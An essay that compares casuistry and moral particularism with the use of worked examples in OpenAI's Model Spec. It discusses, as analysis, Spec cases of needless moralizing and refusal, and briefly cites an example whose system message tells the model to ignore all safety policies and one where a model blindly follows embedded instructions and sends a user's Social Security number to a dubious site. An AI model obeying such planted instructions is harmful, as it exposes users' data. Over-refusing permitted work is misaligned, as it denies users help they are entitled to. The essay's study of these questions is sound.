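Tallmon writes that the early casuists never explained their method but "simply went to work." In *Casuistry as methodology in clinical ethics*, Jonsen (1991) tried to explain it for use in hospitals and divided it into three parts named after scientific ideas: morphology, taxonomy and kinetics.

Morphology means working out the structure of a case. Jonsen places conflicting maxims, such as "do no harm" and "respect the patient's wishes", at the center of the case, with the circumstances around them. To find which maxims conflict, the clinician always asks about four topics: medical indications, the patient's preferences, quality of life, and the social and economic context. Each topic leads to further questions. For instance, a clinician who asks what the patient wants must also ask whether the patient understands the situation and whether anyone is pressuring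 them.

Tallmon describes a man with a terminal heart condition whose ventilator tube distressed him so much that his doctors kept him heavily sedated. An earlier attempt to take him off the machine had led to cardiac arrest. His wife had to choose between prolonging his life in this state and giving him a few days in which he could talk to his family. After discussing it with their son, she concluded that he would choose the few days, because "he's not really living, he's just existing."

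Jonsen's topics help organize this case. The medical facts rule out recovery, and the patient can't state his preferences, so his wife's knowledge of him is crucial. Her remark concerns quality of life as he would judge it. This leaves a fairly clear conflict between the maxim in favor of preserving life, which supports sedation, and the maxim in favor of respecting the patient's wishes, which supports waking him.

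Taxonomy places the case in a series. For decisions about life support, Jonsen begins with a paradigm, a patient who is dead by brain criteria, since nobody has a duty to treat a dead body. He then moves to patients in a persistent vegetative state, and then to patients with diminished mental capacity. Nearly everyone agrees about the first case, and disagreement grows along the series. The clinician has to judge how much the present patient's differences from the paradigm matter.

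Jonsen uses the term "kinetics" for the way a judgment about one case carries over to another, as a moving billiard ball sets a second one in motion. Unprecedented circumstances can also turn a marginal case into a new paradigm, so the stock of clear cases can grow. The comparison with billiards is a little misleading because the laws of physics determine where the second ball goes, while Jonsen offers no such law for moral judgments. He relies on prudence, which Aristotle called *phronesis*, the trained ability to see what matters in a particular situation. His method is a good guide to what a clinician should ask, but it leaves open how much each answer should count.

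### Pascal's charge

The French mathematician and philosopher Blaise Pascal attacked the Jesuit casuists in the *Provincial Letters* (1656–57), written during the trial of his friend Antoine Arnauld. The letters were so successful that casuistry never fully recovered. Pascal charged that a clever casuist could find a circumstance to excuse almost anything, especially for a rich or well-born penitent. In one letter, he ridicules the advice that a gentleman challenged to a duel may go to the appointed place as long as he intends only to defend himself if attacked. In another, he mocks a way to disguise interest on a loan, in which the borrower buys goods on credit at a high price and immediately sells them back to the same merchant for less cash.

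Toulmin concedes that Pascal "no doubt had a point" about favoritism but thinks Pascal drew the wrong conclusion. In Toulmin's view, the remedy for abused discretion is to find better ways of exercising it, because banning it leaves people with rigid rules that are unjust in unusual cases. Spohn adds that maxims and paradigm cases guided the traditional casuists, so they did not judge each situation afresh. Reasoning from cases can also make morality stricter. Toulmin's example is the common law on liability for harm. Judges extended it case by case, first to negligence and later to strict liability, under which people can owe compensation even if they were not at fault.

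These replies show that casuistry doesn't have to be lax, but a confessor who wants to keep a powerful penitent, or anyone judging their own conduct, can still be tempted to make it so. A casuist can guard against this to some extent by honestly comparing the final case with the original paradigm, and not only with its nearest neighbor in the series. The duel fails that test immediately, since two armed men are meeting by appointment to fight. The triple contract is harder to judge, for the reasons that divided the Jesuits.

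### Arras and Strong on sorting cases

The bioethicist John Arras raised a more basic difficulty in 1991 and restated it in *Principles and Particularity* (1994). Any two cases are alike in countless ways and differ in countless others, so to group cases, a casuist must already have some idea of which similarities matter morally. Arras concludes that the sorting is "theory laden", at least in the sense that it depends on some more general moral norm. He mocks the idea that people can see the moral essence of a case by "immaculate perception".

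Arras gives an example that starts from a paradigm of unethical research, the Nazi doctors' hypothermia experiments, in which prisoners died without having consented. The new case is a study of why some nursing-home residents with Alzheimer's disease refuse to eat. They can't give informed consent either. A casuist would note that these subjects are patients and not members of an enslaved ethnic group, and that the researchers only observe, film and treat their eating problems. The casuist would add that the home is regulated and has a review board, the families have consented, and an ethics committee oversees the project. Arras allows that such a study might be far enough from the paradigm to be acceptable. But a casuist who lists these differences, and ignores the subjects' nationality or the year, already believes that danger, captivity and oversight matter in research.

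This is a serious problem only for what Arras calls "hard core" casuists, who, like some moral particularists, regard principles as mere summaries of past decisions. Moderate casuists can accept his conclusion because they think that principles guide judgments about cases and that those judgments lead people to revise the principles. The philosopher John Rawls called this mutual adjustment reflective equilibrium. Arras prefers this version and considers it more faithful to the historical tradition. Jonsen and Toulmin can also reply that the norms of relevance come from the paradigms themselves. Someone who understands why the Nazi experiments were wrong has already learned that consent and danger matter. That reply seems right but incomplete, because a person can recognize an atrocity without knowing how much each of its features contributed to the wrong.

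How people describe a case can also determine which paradigm they choose. Arras asks whether withdrawing a feeding tube is intentional killing or the merciful end of an ineffective treatment. A casuist who starts from murder and one who starts from a dying patient's refusal of treatment could use the same method and reach opposite verdicts.

The bioethicist Carson Strong addressed this problem and four other objections in a 1999 defense of casuistry. Critics had said that casuistry needs more shared belief than a pluralistic society has, can't produce consensus on controversial issues, can't criticize people's intuitions and can't state the grounds for its conclusions. They had also said that its verdict depends on which paradigm one chooses. Strong argued that four of the five objections fail even against Jonsen's method, in which the casuist compares the new case with a single paradigm.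 He claimed that all five fail if the casuist compares it with two or more.

The worry about pluralism has some support in Toulmin's own history of Roman law. He writes that the earliest Roman judges could decide cases without citing rules because Rome was a small community with shared traditions, and that Rome came to rely on rules as it grew into an empire. Still, casuists need agreement only on the clear cases, and the National Commission found enough agreement on those among people of different faiths. It is unfair to test casuistry by whether it produces consensus on controversial issues, since no rival method has done so either. Casuists can also criticize an intuition by showing that it conflicts with firmer judgments about similar cases.

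The objection that Strong thought Jonsen couldn't meet is presumably about how to choose the paradigm. Strong's remedy is to identify the ways cases of a given type can differ morally, find a clear case for each of the main options, and see which the new case resembles more in those respects. For the feeding tube, one paradigm could be a nurse who withholds food from a patient who would recover, and the other a doctor who stops a ventilator at a dying patient's request. The relevant factors would include the chance of recovery, the patient's wishes and the burden of treatment. A permanently unconscious patient who had refused tube feeding in advance is closer to the second paradigm. If there is no record of the patient's wishes, the answer is less clear.

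The comparison also makes the grounds of the verdict explicit, since they are the factors that made one paradigm closer. This improves on Jonsen's version and makes it harder to get a verdict by choosing a convenient starting point. But if one factor favors each paradigm, the casuist can't settle the case by counting factors and still has to decide which factor matters more.

Arras finds the same gap in Richardson's proposal to make norms more specific, since somebody has to decide which competing consideration justifies an exception. Tremblay also objects that a set of norms specific enough to avoid conflicts would be far too long for a working lawyer to consult.

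## How far the Model Spec's use of examples is casuistry

Much of the Model Spec resembles casuistry, since it contains short cases with few details, a verdict on each, and sometimes a reason. But Jonsen and Toulmin's casuist starts with cases that nobody disputes and draws maxims from them, whereas OpenAI states a principle first and then adds cases to show how it applies.

### Clear cases and ordered series

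A paradigm case has to be clear, but OpenAI looks for hard prompts near a decision boundary. The example of helping someone start a tobacco company is a poor paradigm because thoughtful people disagree about whether to help. Readers may accept the verdict only because OpenAI is entitled to decide how its own models behave. A casuist has no such authority, so they need the reader to agree about the paradigm case.

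The Spec has easy examples too, and a casuist would value them more than Mowshowitz does. An example with an overdetermined answer makes a good paradigm, but it is useful only when there is a harder example nearby to compare it with. The case of a user who wants the volume of a bomb in order to buy explosives is easy on its own, but it becomes informative when compared with the case of a user who asks only for the volume.

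Some groups of examples come close to a casuistic series. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI gives four examples under the rule against targeted manipulation of political views. In one, the model writes a persuasive speech in favor of Candidate X at a user's request. In two others, it refuses to write a letter that plays on the insecurities of a neighbor, John, to turn him against the mayor, and posts that stir up anti-government feeling among young British adults by dwelling on their economic anxieties.

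The fourth case falls between the speech and the letter. A 41-year-old father of two is thinking of voting for Candidate X and asks the model to change his mind. Like John, he is a single identifiable target, but he asked to be persuaded. In the compliant response, the model declines to tailor its persuasion and offers relevant facts and general arguments for the other candidate. It then adds points that might interest him "as a parent with young daughters", which is hard to distinguish from tailoring.

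The examples about contact details form a similar group. The model gives out the phone number of the Toronto mayor's office but not her personal cell number. It lists real estate agents in Plano, Texas, with their contact details, but won't compile the home addresses and Social Security numbers of a company's employees.

A casuist would have arranged these cases more carefully. In the series on usury, each new case changed one or two circumstances, so readers could see what had made the difference. The letter to John differs from the speech in both its audience and its use of his weaknesses. The two examples alone don't show whether either feature would have been enough for a refusal, so readers have to get that from the rule. Other principles have too few examples to form a series, such as those on side effects and on creators' rights, which have two each.

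### Maxims and circumstances

Most of the violation labels describe the fault in a single response, though they resemble maxims in being short and giving a reason. "Blindly follows embedded instructions", for example, labels a response in which the model sends a user's Social Security number to a dubious tax website. "A hard refusal is appropriate for malicious intent", which OpenAI puts under a bare refusal to explain how to multiply a dangerous pathogen, does read like an old maxim. Like other maxims, it holds only in most cases. When a user asks for the steps to build a remotely detonated bomb, the compliant response refuses but also offers to discuss how engineers approach remote activation in safe fields.

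The titles of the principles are better candidates for maxims. "Assume best intentions" is short, memorable and general, and it states a presumption that can be overridden. But a user-level default can be overridden by an explicit request even in an ordinary case, while a maxim gives way only when the facts are unusual. Only guidelines can also be overridden by context, so the principles that most resemble maxims are at the bottom of the chain of command. At the top, the ban on precise recipes for methamphetamine applies in every context, even to historical questions.

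The two methods are most alike in their attention to circumstances. A shopkeeper who asks about common shoplifting methods gets a list of what to look out for, while someone who asks how to get away with shoplifting gets a refusal, although much of the information may be the same. The answers differ because of why each person is asking, and "why?" is one of the traditional questions about circumstances. OpenAI admits that a thief could pose as a shopkeeper, but considers it impractical to withhold everything with a possible bad use. It treats such deception as misuse by a person, which its usage policies cover, rather than misbehavior by the model.

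A confessor could question the penitent and often knew him, but a model, as OpenAI points out, rarely knows the user's full situation or what safeguards exist outside the conversation. This limits how much a circumstance can count. A casuist would probably give great weight to the consent of the father who wants to hear the other side. OpenAI gives it little, because anyone could get around the rule by pretending to be the person they want to manipulate. So the model may take the shopkeeper's word but not the father's, a difference OpenAI doesn't explain in these examples. The most likely reason is that a campaign could use the same pretense to produce persuasive messages for thousands of voters.

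The new guidance on context in the October 2026 edition also sets limits that are sensible for anyone judging a case by its circumstances. According to Mowshowitz, the model should adjust to what it knows about a user without overgeneralizing, overriding the details of a request or revealing private information.

### Confidence and stated comparisons

Casuists also said how sure they were of their judgments, and the Spec has no real counterpart to this. OpenAI gives the tooth fairy response the same compliant mark as a refusal to write sexual content about children, though its employees can hardly be equally certain of both. The occasional grade of "Minor issues" shows how bad a response is, but not how confident OpenAI is in that judgment. Authority levels don't show confidence either, since OpenAI could be sure that a user-level default is right and still let users change it.

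In its March 2026 post, OpenAI allows for "judgment calls at the margins", but the examples don't show which verdicts are judgment calls. Anyone extending the examples to new cases needs to know, because a doubtful verdict is a weak basis for the next one, and people should be more willing to abandon it if it leads to an odd conclusion. A brief note on confidence beside the closest calls would be easy to add and would fix much of this problem.

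The Model Spec also usually omits the argument from one case to another. A casuist explains why a new case is more like one paradigm than another. OpenAI places the two roommate ads side by side and leaves the comparison to the reader. It does expect readers to make such comparisons. In the October 2025 overview, OpenAI describes its specific default instructions as "a template for handling conflicts" between goals whose relative importance is hard to articulate.

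One example shows what a fuller explanation could look like. A user on ChatGPT's free plan who is short of money this month is curious about paying for an upgrade. In the compliant response, the model compares the plans and says the free one may still be enough. In the violation, it tells the user to upgrade. A note below explains that recommending a paid plan could be appropriate for a user with different needs, but that OpenAI's conflict of interest calls for caution. The note gives nearly everything a casuist would look for, since it identifies the circumstance behind the verdict and describes a similar case that would come out differently.

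### The analogy with a constitution and case law

OpenAI compares the Spec with a constitution and case law to explain why even a sufficiently intelligent model needs more than a short instruction such as "be helpful and safe". It argues that intelligence alone doesn't determine which ethical tradeoffs to make, and that people couldn't debate the boundaries of the model's behavior if the model made all those decisions itself. A constitution has principles and some concrete rules, but its drafters can't foresee every case, so a working system of government also needs explicit rulings.

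OpenAI says that the Spec is meant to fill all these roles, but does not say that the examples are the case law. They are the obvious candidate because they contain verdicts on particular facts. Revising the Spec also partly resembles litigation. OpenAI often updates the text after finding an ambiguity that leads reasonable readers to different conclusions, and such ambiguities also bring many disputes before the higher courts.

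But examples are less lasting than judicial precedents. In a common-law system, a decision remains in force until a court with the power to overrule it does so. The October 2025 edition requires the model to follow the version of the Spec on which OpenAI trained it and to ignore earlier and later ones. Once OpenAI deletes an example, it has no authority over models trained on the new text. The examples therefore don't build up into a body of decisions that OpenAI has to respect.

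OpenAI argues that published rules constrain change because any change has to be explicit. This is a real constraint, and the public source files make it easier for outsiders to enforce. But it is weaker than the constraint on courts, which are normally expected to explain why they depart from their own precedent. For instance, the changelog entry on side effects that Mowshowitz quotes includes no reason for the principle's lower rank.

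OpenAI writes the principles, the examples and the amendments, so no independent judge can rule against it. In this respect the Model Spec is closer to a statute with built-in illustrations than to case law. Thomas Macaulay drafted the Indian Penal Code of 1860 this way, with short stories about people called A and Z beneath many sections. In one, A cuts down a tree on Z's land, intending to take it dishonestly, and commits theft as soon as the tree is severed. The illustration settles a point that the definition of theft leaves somewhat unclear, but the legislature wrote it, rather than a court that had heard A's side.

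### When an example and a principle disagree

The tooth fairy example fits the honesty principle poorly, so it is the best test of how much authority an example has. If examples are only interpretive aids, the principle should override the example.

The October 2025 text supports another answer, because OpenAI gives each instruction the authority level of the section that contains it. If an example counts as an instruction, the tooth fairy example outranks the user-level honesty principle because it is in a root-level section, and the model should preserve belief in the tooth fairy. OpenAI wants this answer, but the reasoning is absurd, because the example would lose its higher rank if an editor moved it to the honesty section.

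A more sensible reading starts from OpenAI's aim of making the rules fully consistent, so that an apparent conflict between an example and a principle suggests the reader has misunderstood the principle. The example then shows that the honesty principle allows a playful answer when a child may be listening. If no reasonable interpretation of the principle fits the example, OpenAI has made a drafting mistake and should change one or the other. This resembles the moderate casuistry that Arras prefers. It works better for editors than for a model in conversation, which has to answer before OpenAI can revise the text.

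When it is unclear how to apply the Spec, OpenAI wants readers to turn for help to the preamble's three goals, which are to empower users and developers, prevent serious harm, and maintain OpenAI's license to operate. Relying on its most general aims is probably the Spec's clearest departure from casuistry, because a casuist in doubt compares the problem with similar cases. The goals don't help much with the tooth fairy question, since a straight answer and a tactful one could both empower the user, and neither is likely to cause serious harm.

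Two examples can also conflict. In the October 2025 edition, the same request for a sexual story about a high-school student appears twice. In one example, the compliant response is only an apology and a refusal. In the other, it explains the refusal and offers a non-sexual story about the consequences of such abuse. The first example includes a system message with an instruction to ignore all safety policies, which might justify a shorter answer, but OpenAI doesn't say so. The shorter response may be a leftover, because OpenAI had changed its refusal style the month before, according to its release notes, to one intended to be more helpful and transparent. The responses differ only in manner, but a reader can't tell which one to imitate.

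### Reasons and parties

When a judge gives a reason for a decision, lawyers can argue that the decision doesn't apply to a new case in which that reason is absent. The example of the undecided father allows this kind of argument because OpenAI says what would go wrong if the model complied. If a future system could reliably confirm that the user was who he claimed to be, the stated reason would no longer apply, and someone could argue for giving him the tailored case he asked for. OpenAI might still object to tailored persuasion on other grounds, but it would have to state them.

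Most labels give a critic less to work with. The one on the tobacco example identifies the fault, but the reader has to look to the surrounding principle for why demanding an ethical justification is wrong. That is often enough, since an example pair should be read with the prose above it. The missing explanation matters more in examples such as the resignation letter, where the prose seems to support the opposite verdict. Legal theorists have worked out precise rules for how past decisions limit new ones, but those rules require a record of which factors favored each side.

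A court also hears from people who want different outcomes. In a Model Spec example, OpenAI writes the request, both answers and the verdict, and no one argues for the answer marked as a violation. Some violations are so weak that few readers would defend them, such as the one in the free plan example that opens with "You should definitely upgrade!" A polite recommendation of the paid plan, with two or three plausible reasons, would have shown much more clearly where OpenAI draws the line.

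Traditional casuists also invented cases without facing cross-examination, but they published their reasons and disputed one another's conclusions, as the Jesuits did over the triple contract, so readers could compare opposing opinions. A user has less opportunity to dispute a verdict with a model, because OpenAI instructs it to refuse, in general, to argue about how higher-level instructions apply to what it is doing. This is a reasonable defense against manipulation, since people use clever arguments to get dangerous help, but it also means that anyone with a good objection has to take it to OpenAI.

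### Who chooses and describes the cases

In *Case Method and Casuistry* (1994), the philosopher Loretta Kopelman argued that bias can enter at every stage of reasoning from cases. It can affect how people describe and frame a case, which cases they select, and which paradigm they choose for comparison. By bias she meant an unwarranted inclination, or a particular perspective, that leads to mistaken or one-sided judgments. Like Arras, she thought people need general views to decide which features of a case are relevant. She added that some of those views are unwarranted and others are only one reasonable perspective among several. People who believe they are reasoning from cases alone are unlikely to notice the bias.

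The details OpenAI chose for the Spec's examples could affect how readers judge them. The user who asks for a resignation letter, for instance, needs a stable income. If the user instead had an abusive manager and a year's salary in the bank, pausing before drafting the letter would look much worse. The choice of comparison also matters. OpenAI followed the roommate ad that excludes white people with one that excludes parents. An ad that excluded people over sixty would have been a harder second case and might have led readers to draw the line elsewhere.

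Bias in the selection of examples is the hardest kind to detect, because readers don't see the cases that OpenAI left out. The emphasis on needless refusals is understandable, since OpenAI's users complain about preachy chatbots, but a child-protection charity choosing the same number of examples would probably have chosen a rather different set.

Part of Kopelman's argument targets people who claim that cases come before principles and can replace them. OpenAI doesn't claim this. It prints its general views above the examples, so readers can check whether a case fits the stated principle and can object to the principle itself. This makes bias easier to find, but it doesn't prevent anyone from choosing cases that make a principle look better than it is.

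### Internal review and public feedback

OpenAI's first safeguard against a one-sided choice of cases is internal review. Staff from research, engineering, product, safety, policy, legal, communications and other departments comment on the Spec, and a broad group of them approves the final changes. OpenAI says it was pleasantly surprised that they can often reach real consensus, especially when they write down the tradeoffs precisely enough to make disagreements concrete.

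According to Toulmin, the National Commission's members disagreed when they gave their reasons, whereas OpenAI's employees seem to reach agreement by spelling theirs out. The employees' consensus is still less impressive than the Commission's, because they all work for the same company and share an interest in its success. Review by many departments should catch a careless description or one person's pet theory, but it is less likely to catch an assumption that almost everyone at OpenAI shares.

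The second safeguard is outside feedback, which OpenAI collects through forms and published criticism. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) also describes pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behavior and proposed rules. OpenAI acknowledged that these studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives, but said that early findings had directly informed some modifications.

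OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) gives a much fuller account of a later survey. About 1,000 people who could read English took part, from 19 countries, with roughly a third in the United States. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the right behavior is debatable, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Spec. On average, participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

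That is fairly high agreement, but it measures support for the Spec only indirectly. The participants didn't have to read the document, and their views were compared with one model's interpretation of it. OpenAI notes that earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced that interpretation. Where the text was vague, the model may have relied on what people usually like, which would raise the agreement.

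For Kopelman's problem, the more important limitation is that OpenAI selected the prompts. Participants could reject a verdict and explain what the responses had missed, but they couldn't replace the cases with ones they thought more important. They also judged each case in isolation, whereas good casuistry would have compared related cases. As OpenAI points out, someone might approve of an erotic story without considering how the same permission could affect children.

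OpenAI changed the Model Spec in response to the survey, adopting some proposals, deferring others and rejecting others on grounds of principle or feasibility. It was less willing to change principles with higher authority, and it wanted more deliberation and expert input before making the more consequential changes. In its notes on the September 2025 edition, OpenAI credits the process with "several other improvements" but doesn't list them. The researchers had not asked the participants whether the proposed wording expressed what they meant.

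OpenAI researchers later used the same survey to study people's reasons. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) released 986 of the prompts with around 15,000 criteria for judging responses to them. Participants had rated ready-made criteria from −10 to 10, according to how strongly they wanted a response to meet or avoid them, and could write their own. In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. One criterion was that the model should state a clear moral objection, and another was that it should remain neutral and not scold.

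This is the same disagreement about moralizing that OpenAI settled with a single verdict in the tobacco company example. The full dataset preserves the disagreement, but the researchers also made a shorter version with no more than four highly rated and compatible criteria for each prompt, which omits both of these criteria. The shorter list keeps a warning about legal risk and a challenge to the stereotype. It is easier to apply, but it doesn't show that people disagreed about whether the model should condemn the manager.

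Hitzig and colleagues tested the criteria on new responses to 140 of the prompts, with 982 people as judges. Individuals preferred the response that scored better on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking in about three-quarters of comparisons. The stated reasons therefore predict the group's preferences reasonably well, but an individual's only modestly. Because the test reused old prompts, it doesn't show whether reasons given for one case would produce the right verdict in another. The researchers also stress that the criteria represent the participants' views and not OpenAI's, so they can't serve as the missing explanations for the Spec's own verdicts.

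*Case Repositories* (2023), by K. J. Kevin Feng and colleagues, proposes a method much closer to casuistry. Experts in a field would identify the features that matter in its cases, a language model would generate variations on a starting set of questions, and members of the public would judge and improve the results. The judged cases could serve as precedents for how an AI model should behave. This would give people outside a company some influence over the cases themselves, which OpenAI's survey did not, though Kopelman would presumably still question who chose the experts.

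## Moral particularism and learning from cases

Casuists accept that maxims hold only in most cases, but they still use them and compare new cases with paradigm cases. Moral particularists doubt that good moral judgment requires either maxims or paradigms. If particularists are right, well-chosen examples could in theory teach someone to judge well without accompanying principles, and the prose that conveys most of the Model Spec's moral guidance would be less necessary than OpenAI thinks.

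Jonathan Dancy, particularism's leading defender, gave his fullest statement of the view in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), which defines it as the claim that the possibility of moral thought doesn't depend on a suitable supply of moral principles. Chappell (2005), in a review also titled *Ethics without Principles*, objects that this claim is too easy to prove if taken literally, because moral thought could be possible without principles only in the sense that it is possible to type a whole novel with one's elbows. Chappell therefore takes Dancy to mean that people who judge well don't need principles. Dancy says much the same in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Moral Particularism*, which calls principles "at best crutches" that a morally sensitive person wouldn't require.

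He distinguishes two kinds of principle. An absolute principle, such as "breaking a promise is always wrong", gives a final verdict on every act of a certain type. Under a contributory principle, breaking a promise always counts against an act, but something else may still justify it. The classic theory of contributory principles is the list of basic duties that the philosopher W. D. Ross published in 1930. Ross relied on judgment to decide which duty matters more when two conflict.

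Absolute principles are easier to attack, because two of them can't both be true if one forbids an act that the other requires. OpenAI largely avoids this problem at the Spec's root level by writing prohibitions there, since a model can nearly always obey several at once by doing nothing. Most of the philosophical dispute is about contributory principles.

### How particularists use past cases

Dancy doesn't expect people to judge every case from scratch. In his account, someone with experience of cruelty knows a range of differences that cruelty can make, and can recognize a new one. He compares this to knowing the word "and". In "John and Mary lifted the boulder", the word does more than join two statements, since neither John nor Mary lifted it alone. Fluent speakers understand the sentence without comparing it to a standard use of "and". Dancy thinks a good moral judge likewise needs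 "no limited set of paradigm cases".

Dancy disagrees here with Jonsen and Toulmin, who treat paradigm cases as fixed points. He thinks a past case shows only how a feature might matter. If a lack of consent made one medical study wrong, a person can reasonably suspect that it matters in the next study and should check whether it does, but can't infer that it must.

Dancy agrees that two similar cases can deserve different verdicts only if they differ in some relevant way. His opponents, whom he calls generalists, might insist on a principle that captures the difference. A particularist would accept a reason that applies to this pair of cases, and some particularists wouldn't require even that.

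OpenAI expects readers to apply its verdicts to similar requests, so it uses its examples more as a casuist would than as a particularist would. A particularist would treat an example pair as a reminder of something to watch for.

### The argument from holism

The main argument for particularism rests on the holism of reasons, the claim that a feature which counts for an act in one case may count for nothing, or against it, in another. Dancy's argument has roughly these steps:

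1. Reasons for belief depend on context. An object's looking red is normally a reason to believe that it is red. But suppose the observer believes they have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue. The same appearance is now a reason to believe that the object is blue.
2. Ordinary reasons for action depend on context too. The fact that an act is illegal usually counts against it, but it can count in favor for someone protesting against a law that interferes in private life.
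3. Moral reasons work in the same way as other reasons. Nobody can say with much confidence which reasons are the moral ones, so it would be strange if those had a logic of their own.
4. Moral reasons therefore depend on context.
5. A contributory principle gives a feature the same force wherever it occurs.
6. Moral thought therefore doesn't depend on contributory principles.

In the drug example, the red appearance stops supporting the belief that the object is red at all, rather than just being outweighed by stronger evidence. Dancy thinks moral features can work the same way. Wiping a torturer's brow may be considerate, but that is no reason to do it. The pleasure people take in watching a hanging makes the hanging worse. He thinks even promises have odd exceptions, such as when a person has promised not to keep their next three promises.

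Brad Hooker rejects most of this argument. In *Moral Particularism—Wrong and Bad* (1999), he suggests that the whole reason to believe an object is red is that it looks red and conditions are normal, and that this combination always supports the belief. Dancy also says that a place's being empty is sometimes a reason to go there and sometimes a reason to stay away. Hooker replies that a secluded spot may be delightful in sunshine and traumatic at midnight, but that the underlying reasons, to seek what benefits us and avoid what harms us, are the same at both times.

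Hooker would qualify moral principles in a similar way. He proposes that a promise to do something always counts in favor of doing it, as long as the act is morally permissible and the promise wasn't obtained by coercion or deception. Non-sadistic pleasure always counts in favor of an act, and sadistic pleasure perhaps always counts against it. He also doubts the comparison between belief and action, because someone who rightly breaks a promise in an emergency still owes an apology, while evidence that turns out to be misleading no longer seems to count for anything.

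Dancy answers that Hooker's longer formulas mix reasons with "enabling conditions". The promise is the reason to act, while the absence of coercion is an enabling condition, which allows the promise to be a reason without being a reason itself. This matches how people talk. Someone who says they are helping a friend move house because they promised to would sound very odd if they added that nobody had threatened them. But separating the reason from its enabling conditions doesn't show that nobody can list those conditions, and a complete list would effectively be a principle.

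### Whether holism rules out principles

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge developed this objection into the most influential reply to Dancy. They argue that particularism doesn't follow from holism, because reasons can depend on context in a regular way.

A staircase light with one switch upstairs and one downstairs is a model of this. Moving the downstairs switch up turns the light on if the upstairs switch is down, and off if the upstairs switch is up. The effect of each switch depends entirely on the other's position, yet one short rule covers every case: the light is on when exactly one switch is up.

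Moral theories can have the same structure. In *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), another entry in the Stanford encyclopedia, McKeever and Ridge give Immanuel Kant as an example. On their reading, Kant thinks the happiness an act would bring someone counts in its favor when that happiness is consistent with his supreme principle, the categorical imperative, and otherwise counts for nothing. Happiness is then a variable reason, but hardly anyone would call Kant a particularist.

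Dancy replied in 2004 that principles might be compatible with holism but would then be "cosmic accidents". If nothing about reasons requires them to follow a pattern, it would be luck if they did. McKeever and Ridge answer that this depends on what goodness is. If being good were the same thing as being a pleasure without malice, pleasure would count in favor of some acts and not others, and the principle that distinguishes them would be no accident.

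Chappell turns the charge of luck against Dancy. Suppose that every imaginable killing of an innocent person has something morally against it. Either this is an astonishing coincidence or there is a reason for it. Anyone who states that reason in general terms has stated a principle.

McKeever and Ridge are right that holism and principles are compatible. Dancy's examples show that simple principles have exceptions, which few of his opponents would deny. To establish particularism, he must also show that the exceptions never run out, or at least that moral thought doesn't depend on their running out. It is hard to see how any number of examples could show that the exceptions never run out. Adding clauses to a principle sometimes seems endless, but that may only mean that nobody has yet found the right principle.

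Their entry describes another difficulty, which Selim Berker raised in 2007. Particularists say that a reason "counts in favor" of an act, but Berker thinks they are also committed to denying that any finite formula takes us from all the reasons in a case to the overall verdict. He argues that without such a formula it is no longer clear what counting in favor means.

Particularists also have to explain why some features matter so much more often than others. If anything can be a reason in the right context, then so can the color of someone's shoelaces. McKeever and Ridge, in *Turning on Default Reasons*, warn that this threatens to flatten the moral landscape by putting shoelaces on a level with pain and promises, which are plainly more important. Dancy answers that some features matter by default. Pain is bad unless something explains why it isn't, while shoelace color matters only if something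 explains why. This is sensible, but it brings particularism much closer to the maxims of the casuists, which also hold unless something unusual intervenes.

Cullity (2002), in *Particularism and Presumptive Reasons*, discusses a milder position, "weak particularism", on which some features change their force between cases and others never do. Weak particularists can't argue from a general holism about reasons, because they accept exceptions to it, so they have to show feature by feature which reasons vary. This takes more work, but the view fits ordinary moral opinion better. Most people would accept that the force of a promise depends on how it was obtained, but would be much more reluctant to say that the reason against torturing a child for fun varies between cases.

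### Hooker's argument from predictability

Hooker also has a practical objection. He imagines two farmers, Patty and Gerry, who each ask for help with this week's harvest and promise to help with yours next month. Without that help you will go bankrupt, and you can make a deal with only one of them. You can't sue, and neither has a reputation to lose. All you know about them is their moral outlook and that both are fully committed to doing what they think is right.

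Gerry is a generalist in Ross's style. He believes that an honest, uncoerced promise always has weight. He would break his promise if a relative's or friend's life or limb depended on it, but not to spend the week working for a famine charity. It isn't clear how close the friend would have to be, or how great the danger, but only a limited number of things could stop him from keeping his promise. Patty is a particularist. When next month comes, she might decide that her promise carries no weight, and since she thinks any fact can be relevant, any fact might lead her to that decision. Hooker concludes that you should deal with Gerry.

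He doesn't assume that Patty would act wrongly. He points out that someone who never broke a promise would be even more reliable than Gerry, but would sometimes do the wrong thing. He claims that if particularism and Ross's view were otherwise equally plausible, it would count heavily in favor of Ross's view that it makes trust between strangers possible.

Dancy replies that we can rely on people "by and large to do what is right in the circumstances". We already rely on them to act sensibly without first asking for their principles of rationality. Patty will be predictable if she assesses the reasons correctly. Chappell grants that Gerry is predictable only to people who know his principles, but still thinks it is easier to work out what follows from a principle than from a set of reasons that can each count for an action in one case and against it in another.

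Hooker's comparison is a little unfair to Patty. He describes what Gerry cares about but says only that Patty rejects principles. If you knew how she had treated her last hundred promises, you could probably predict her quite well, but you would be relying on a pattern she had made no commitment to maintain. McKeever and Ridge concede that the question is partly empirical. They mention research in other fields that mostly finds rules outperform expert judgment, but add that generalists still need to show that flexible principles combined with judgment are more predictable than judgment alone.

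OpenAI is in much the same position as the two farmers, because strangers have to decide whether to rely on its models. It writes out the defaults partly to make the models predictable. If it published only a record of good verdicts, users would be roughly where Patty's neighbors are, with evidence of what the model has done but no statement of what it is committed to.

### The argument from patterns

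Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith made an objection in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that bears more directly on learning from examples. They begin with how our moral judgments can change as we learn more about a case. We hear that someone broke a promise and think the act was wrong. Then we learn that breaking it was the only way to save a life, and we decide it was right. When we learn that many more people died as a result, we think it was wrong again.

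They then consider how we learned the word "wrong". Each of us heard other people apply it to a finite number of acts, yet we now apply it to new acts and other speakers usually understand us. If the acts that people call wrong had nothing in common that we could describe without moral vocabulary, the examples we learned from would have given us no basis for applying the word to new ones. Jackson, Pettit and Smith conclude that there must be a pattern connecting such descriptions with moral verdicts, and that this is enough to refute particularism.

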